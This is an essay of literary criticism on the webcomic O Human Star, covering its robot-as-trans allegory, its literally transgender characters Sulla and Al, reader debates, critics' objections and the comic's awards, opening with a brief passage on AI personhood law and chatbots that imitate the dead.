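Companies now sell chatbots that imitate the dead, but fuller revival remains a hope. The 2025 *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*, from the Rothblatts' Terasem Movement Transreligion, has one piece on "interviewing the deceased" and another on the progress of "mindfiles", collections of personal data from which software might one day rebuild someone. The law has not moved toward Tsade's position either. Idaho and Utah have statutes that rule out legal personhood for AI. Yet legal personhood need not be all or nothing. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article comparing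 AI with embryos, notes that Utah permits some abortions but otherwise counts the killing of a fetus as homicide. Elsewhere, legal personhood has expanded. In *Do Androids Dream of Human Rights?* (May 2026), Hames pointed to companies with religious freedom and to rivers that are legal persons in New Zealand, and asked the literary scholar Lisa Siraganian whether to believe the chatbot Claude when it argues for its own personhood. When Tsade's filing appeared, a commenter on O Human Star wrote that a robot's ability to prepare such paperwork "all but proves" that synthetic personhood would one day be law. Chatbots can now draft the same papers on request, and can draft the case against them just as readily.

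## Robots, transgender characters and the comic's queer readership

*O Human Star* uses robots as an allegory for transgender people and also includes a robot who is transgender, sometimes doing both in the same conversation. In the allegory, a robot's wish for a different body represents a human's wish to transition, and the robot need not have a gender. A robot who is literally transgender has a gender other than the one people first gave her, and she would still be transgender if the author rewrote her as a human. Much of the arguing among the comic's readers came from people who had noticed only one of these uses.

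### "You pass really well"

Sulla is literally transgender. Brendan built her a series of bodies as she grew up, and when she was about thirteen she asked for the next one to be a girl's. *Some of Us Are Staring at the Stars* (Hagen, 2023), a dissertation on how trans people use speculative fiction, describes Brendan as surprised and unsure, though he helped her build it. Delliquanti saved the conversation for the long flashback in chapter six. Readers on O Human Star quoted her line, "Brendan, I don't think I'm supposed to be a boy anymore. Ever." A human child could say the same thing. Being synthetic made it easier for Sulla to change her body, because Brendan was going to build her another one anyway, but it didn't make her a girl.

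Readers who had only the early chapters had less information. Gizmodo still used "transgender" in its headline, while Graphic Policy's *O Human Star Vol. 1* says only that Brendan's grief led him to create "a female version of Alastair", which reads as if he chose her gender.

At breakfast soon after his arrival, Al tells Sulla, "You pass really well," and she looks up, thrilled, and asks, "For real?" She thinks he means that she passes as a girl, but he explains that apart from the flying she looks "positively human". In the transcript by Comics and Queeries, she answers only, "I — Oh, human. Oh." Then she credits Brendan, saying he has been working on her for so long that he must have made her look convincing. Al, apparently without noticing the misunderstanding, adds that she could pass for any regular sixteen-year-old girl, and she corrects him ("Fifteen") with a hint of pride.

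Sulla can mishear "you pass" because the phrase could refer to her being a robot or to her being transgender. These are separate worries for her, and Al starts by reassuring her about the wrong one. If being a robot merely stood for being transgender, the phrase would have only one meaning here and the misunderstanding could not happen.

Mey Rude, who reviewed the comic for Autostraddle, called the moment "devastatingly cute" and wrote that Sulla's reaction resonated with her as a trans woman. She thought the concept of passing was "ridiculous and messed up", and that telling a trans person they pass is less of a compliment than people imagine. But she also thought a girl of Sulla's age would want to hear it.

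The café scene in chapter three is closer to allegory. When Sulla explains that most synthetics cannot afford a human-looking body, Comics and Queeries see a clear analogy with the cost of transitioning and health systems that don't support it. Hagen calls the conversation a "very thinly veiled discussion" of trans passing. Nobody mentions the gender of the robots at the other tables, so they seem only to stand in for trans people, whereas Sulla is trans herself. Hagen also quotes the scholar micha cárdenas's remark that passing "requires an observer". This fits the scene well, since Sulla passes as human with almost every human she meets but with none of the robots in the café.

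### What Al was hiding

Al is harder to read because for most of the comic he looks like a closeted gay man. The clues make more sense on a second reading. When he cuts his hand to see what is underneath, an engineer's curiosity is enough to explain it. According to Comics and Queeries, his later nightmare, in which a figure like Brendan skins him, is a more violent version of the same search. One explanation, also from Comics and Queeries, is that Brendan loves Al as a man, and Al feels like a liar because he isn't one. This accounts for the dream better than the fact that Al is a robot whose skin somebody made and put on him, since Brendan builds synthetic bodies for a living and hardly needs to tear one open to see inside.

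Colonel Lee, who is interested in Al's work, takes him seriously largely because he seems properly masculine. Lee at first condescends to Brendan and the other engineers, who are either less conventionally manly or not men. Lee's respect rewards Al for playing a masculine part he dislikes, which must have made it harder to stop.

Some of the evidence comes from Al's human life, before he had a robot body that could serve as an allegory. Commenters on O Human Star remembered that Al had wanted to shave off his beard, that Brendan had objected, and that Al finally did it shortly before the fight that ended their relationship. One of them connected this with *The Bear That Wasn't*, a story in which everybody tells a bear that he is just a man in a fur coat who needs a shave. "Bear" is also gay slang for a large, hairy man, which is how most new readers would see Al. Another reader pointed out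 that Al had worked so hard at being tough that he ignored a fatal disease.

A poster above Al's bed on the first page shows a woman in a crown of stars with a large star floating between her hands. Hagen follows the poster through the comic, including into the house where Brendan lives after Al's death, and reads it as the part of himself that Al will not acknowledge. When Al wakes up as a robot, his second body suits him no better than his first. One reader who went back to the waking scene noticed that the panel darkens at the words "everything should feel reassuringly familiar".

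In chapter seven, Al tells Brendan that he was never a man and adds, "I don't know what I am," while Sulla listens. Delliquanti lays out the page so that Al and Brendan seem to have their backs to each other, although they are standing face to face.

The comments under that page were heated. Some readers looked for explanations other than Al being trans, suggesting that he was calling himself a coward, had no gender, or felt wrong in any humanoid body. This exasperated trans readers and others. In fairness to the first group, Al had only said what he was not, and a few people who were sure he was trans also thought he might turn out to be non-binary.

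A more interesting complaint was that the revelation took something away from Sulla, because if Al was trans too, her gender was one less thing that belonged to her alone. At least one person who felt this way was trans. Another reader calculated that if one person in a hundred is trans, and half of those are women, the chance that two people are both trans women is about 1 in 40,000, too small for coincidence. Someone replied, "Whence the assumption of independence?" They were right, because Sulla's mind began as a copy of Al's, so their genders aren't independent and her coming out was evidence about Al. A commenter at Autostraddle had worked this out years earlier, writing that robots in the comic have gender because their personalities come from humans, and that Al didn't seem to be a cis man (one who isn't trans).

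The best answer to whether this diminishes Sulla came from a reader who grew up among immigrant families and whose parent once called them a clone. This reader knew many families in which a child came out after older relatives had lived and died in the closet. The child shares something with those relatives without being a second attempt at their lives. Another commenter asked whether anyone had thought Al and Brendan were too alike when both seemed to be cis gay men.

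### The body Delliquanti didn't draw

By the last chapter, Al is "she". Delliquanti's online notes in *Welcome to O Human Star* (2024) include one for page 34, dated July 9, 2020, that reads only "Her." Hagen observes that Al calls herself "not a man" but never uses the word "woman", so Hagen relies on the pronouns that Al and Brendan use for the new body. Delliquanti's closing note also calls Al "she". There is little doubt about Al's gender, though she never announces it as Sulla did at thirteen.

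Under the last page of O Human Star, Delliquanti explained why the comic does not show what Al looks like in her new body. They felt that the "Word of God" (fan slang for an author's official ruling) on her appearance would not measure up to what each reader imagined. Hagen describes the final panels as showing Al going to sleep in the old body, followed by a figure with long hair among stars. The figure has a large star over her chest, repeating the image on the poster Al had kept above her bed for years instead of showing her actual new appearance.

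Many readers liked that Al's future was left open. One pictured Al trying out hairstyles and muscles and changing every week, like a teenager. A trans reader wrote that the open future matched their own experience, because transition had meant "infinite possibilities" after the closet. A cis man admitted that he had hoped Al would give up gender altogether. Another reader's spouse had realized they were trans during the comic's run and was just beginning to transition. That reader thanked Delliquanti for Brendan, who had shown them how to keep loving a partner through it.

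The harshest criticism of O Human Star came from a trans reader who had followed the comic for all eight years. They thought the ending dismissed several problems, including trauma that went beyond transphobia, a thin present-day relationship between Al and Brendan, and Sulla's belief that she was a failed copy. In their view, the comic resolved all of these with one perfect transition, after which "life may now begin". They wanted the story of an older person who has more than gender to sort out, and said they had rarely seen it told. Someone replied that Al tells Brendan about her fears just before the transfer, which hardly suggests that the new body will fix everything.

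That reply is accurate, but Delliquanti's own note places the story "before her life began", which is close to the phrase the critic objected to. Hagen similarly complains that stopping at the transfer treats physical transition as an ending and repeats the familiar "wrong body" story, which attributes a trans person's troubles to their body. Readers at MetaFilter who had no such objection also found the ending hurried. Delliquanti has since described the kind of story the critic wanted more of. In Seattle Gay News' *Queer 201*, they contrast the simple "Queer 101" stories that publishers expect young readers to want with messier "Queer 201" ones, about matters like being yourself while holding down a job.

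### Metaphor, and "literally being trans"

In her 2016 guide for ComicsAlliance, Emma Lawson praised Delliquanti because they don't "use robots as a metaphor for queer and trans issues" but work robots and these issues into the story together. In 2024, however, Delliquanti told Write On! Radio that they liked being a robot as an allegory for being trans, and also as something that "compounds into literally being trans". Delliquanti's description fits the whole comic better. Lawson is right about Sulla, whose gender is explicit, but the café scene plainly uses robots as a metaphor, and the metaphor works better because the girl explaining how synthetics change their bodies has transitioned herself.

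Delliquanti also told Write On! Radio that mainstream society finds these ideas frightening, and that allegory makes them easier to think about. But a reader can see only the allegory. Delliquanti described this in a roundtable that Gillman led for The Comics Journal, probably in 2019 or 2020, since the comic was still running but was already open about its trans themes. Some readers preferred to take every hint of transness as allegory, in a story that was really about someone ceasing to be human. Others told Delliquanti, "I clocked [recognized] this character as trans back in 2013!"

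Delliquanti attributed the difference to "a language of tells" that people notice only if they are in a position to. They had learned that many of their female readers were trans women who had gone into programming or IT, and these readers recognized Sulla's type at once. Gillman had seen the same thing with their comic *As the Crow Flies*, where most trans readers understood the character Sydney immediately and everyone else took longer. But one trans woman said in the comments on *O Human Star* that the news about Al had "blindsided" her. Another reader had expected it for at least five years and still had doodles from 2014 of Al after transition, looking like the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt.

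Delliquanti told ComicsAlliance that when they began developing the comic they had not come out and "didn't really know what my deal was". They knew they would have to research trans people's lives, and as they learned more about gender and sexuality they understood themselves better. In the 2024 interview with Write On! Radio, they recalled deciding to read more queer comics and books "as an ally", because it seemed the responsible thing to do, and ending up reconsidering their own identity. The dream that started the comic already included a robot who had become a woman, so Delliquanti had the trans character well before they knew why she interested them.

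They compared this with *The Matrix*, which many people loved before its directors, the Wachowski sisters, came out as trans women. Audiences then said, "Oh, that's why." Hagen tells a similar story about Maddy Thorson, who made the 2018 video game *Celeste*. Players kept asking whether its heroine, Madeline, was trans, and Thorson eventually realized that both of them were. Hagen likens this to Al seeing Sulla for the first time. Thorson's experience seems closer to Delliquanti's own, since both worked something out about themselves by making fiction about it.

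### Whether robots dehumanize

Gillman objected at the roundtable that people already treat queer and trans people as less than human, and that much fiction uses monsters to represent outsiders. The objection applies directly to *O Human Star* because a comic whose trans characters are machines could reinforce the insult.

Dylan Edwards, the other cartoonist at the roundtable, replied that trans people who grew up without characters like themselves often related to monsters, because nobody expects a monster to behave like a proper man or woman. A non-binary commenter on O Human Star described much the same feeling about robots and animals. This explains why such characters appeal to trans readers, but it doesn't show that they are harmless when other people read about them. Edwards also gave a stronger answer, which is that the humans in Edwards's own stories vary in race, gender and sexuality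 as much as the monsters do, so being queer never separates the two groups.

Delliquanti said that queer monster stories are partly power fantasies, in which society may reject you but at least you can turn into a wolf. Delliquanti doesn't think of their own robots as monsters, though.

*O Human Star* does fairly well by Edwards's standard. Brendan is human and gay. A commenter on the comic noted that Delliquanti gave Lucille bisexual colors and Ty genderqueer ones in a Pride drawing, and both characters are human. More importantly, Al was not a man at any point in life as a human, so the comic doesn't support the idea that being trans is something that happens to machines. Part of the objection still holds, because both Sulla and Al transition in synthetic bodies and none of the main characters is an openly trans human woman.

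### Reviews, awards and a dissertation

Delliquanti had drawn only a small part of the comic when it became one of the winners of the 2012 Queer Press Grant from Prism Comics, an organization that supports LGBTQ comics. In 2016 it won Best in Show and Best Self-Published Work at the DINK Awards. According to the Queer Comics Database, it also won a 2018 Prism Award for best webcomic. It was nominated for an Ignatz Award in 2015 and, according to ComicsAlliance, a Lambda Literary Award in 2016, but won neither. It also made the long list for the 2017 James Tiptree Jr. Award, which honors science fiction and fantasy about gender.

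Reviewers mostly loved the comic. Writing for Polygon in August 2020, as it was ending, Samantha Riedel called it the best robot comic in a decade. The Beat named it one of the best comics of the 2010s. Its reviewer had at first worried that Delliquanti would romanticize a love affair between an older man and a much younger one without examining it, but soon changed their mind, and especially liked how Sulla's trouble making friends comes from being both trans and synthetic. A MetaFilter reader remarked that in much fiction about superintelligent machines everyone simply becomes genderfluid, and was glad to find something "more solidly grounded in lived experience".

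Hagen's dissertation, which is about how trans people survive by imagining lives they have not had, offers the most detailed reading. Hagen sees Sulla as such a life for Al. This fits their first meeting, when Al is less upset at finding another copy than at finding that the copy is a girl. After confronting Brendan, he goes outside and sits with his head in his hands. Hagen thinks Al envies Sulla, and that the envy is useful because Al learns from it what to want. Looking after Sulla then becomes a way for Al to be kind to a part of himself he had always been ashamed of. But this reading can make Sulla sound like a device for Al's benefit, which is what some of the commenters had feared.

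Hagen's dissertation also criticizes the comic for treating transition as a project of individual self-creation and for promising a happy future that, in practice, is open mostly to white, middle-class people. The point about money is easy to confirm, because Brendan's fortune made Sulla's and Al's bodies possible, although Delliquanti has Sulla admit this in the café. Hagen also writes that this "multicultural utopia" fails to account for histories of racial violence. That criticism is harder to answer, because an underclass of robots lets Delliquanti show discrimination but cannot stand in for what has happened to the humans of the same city. Delliquanti returned to Minneapolis in *Adversary* (2021), a realistic novella set during the pandemic, when, as Seattle Gay News noted, the city's politics had been under national scrutiny since the George Floyd protests.
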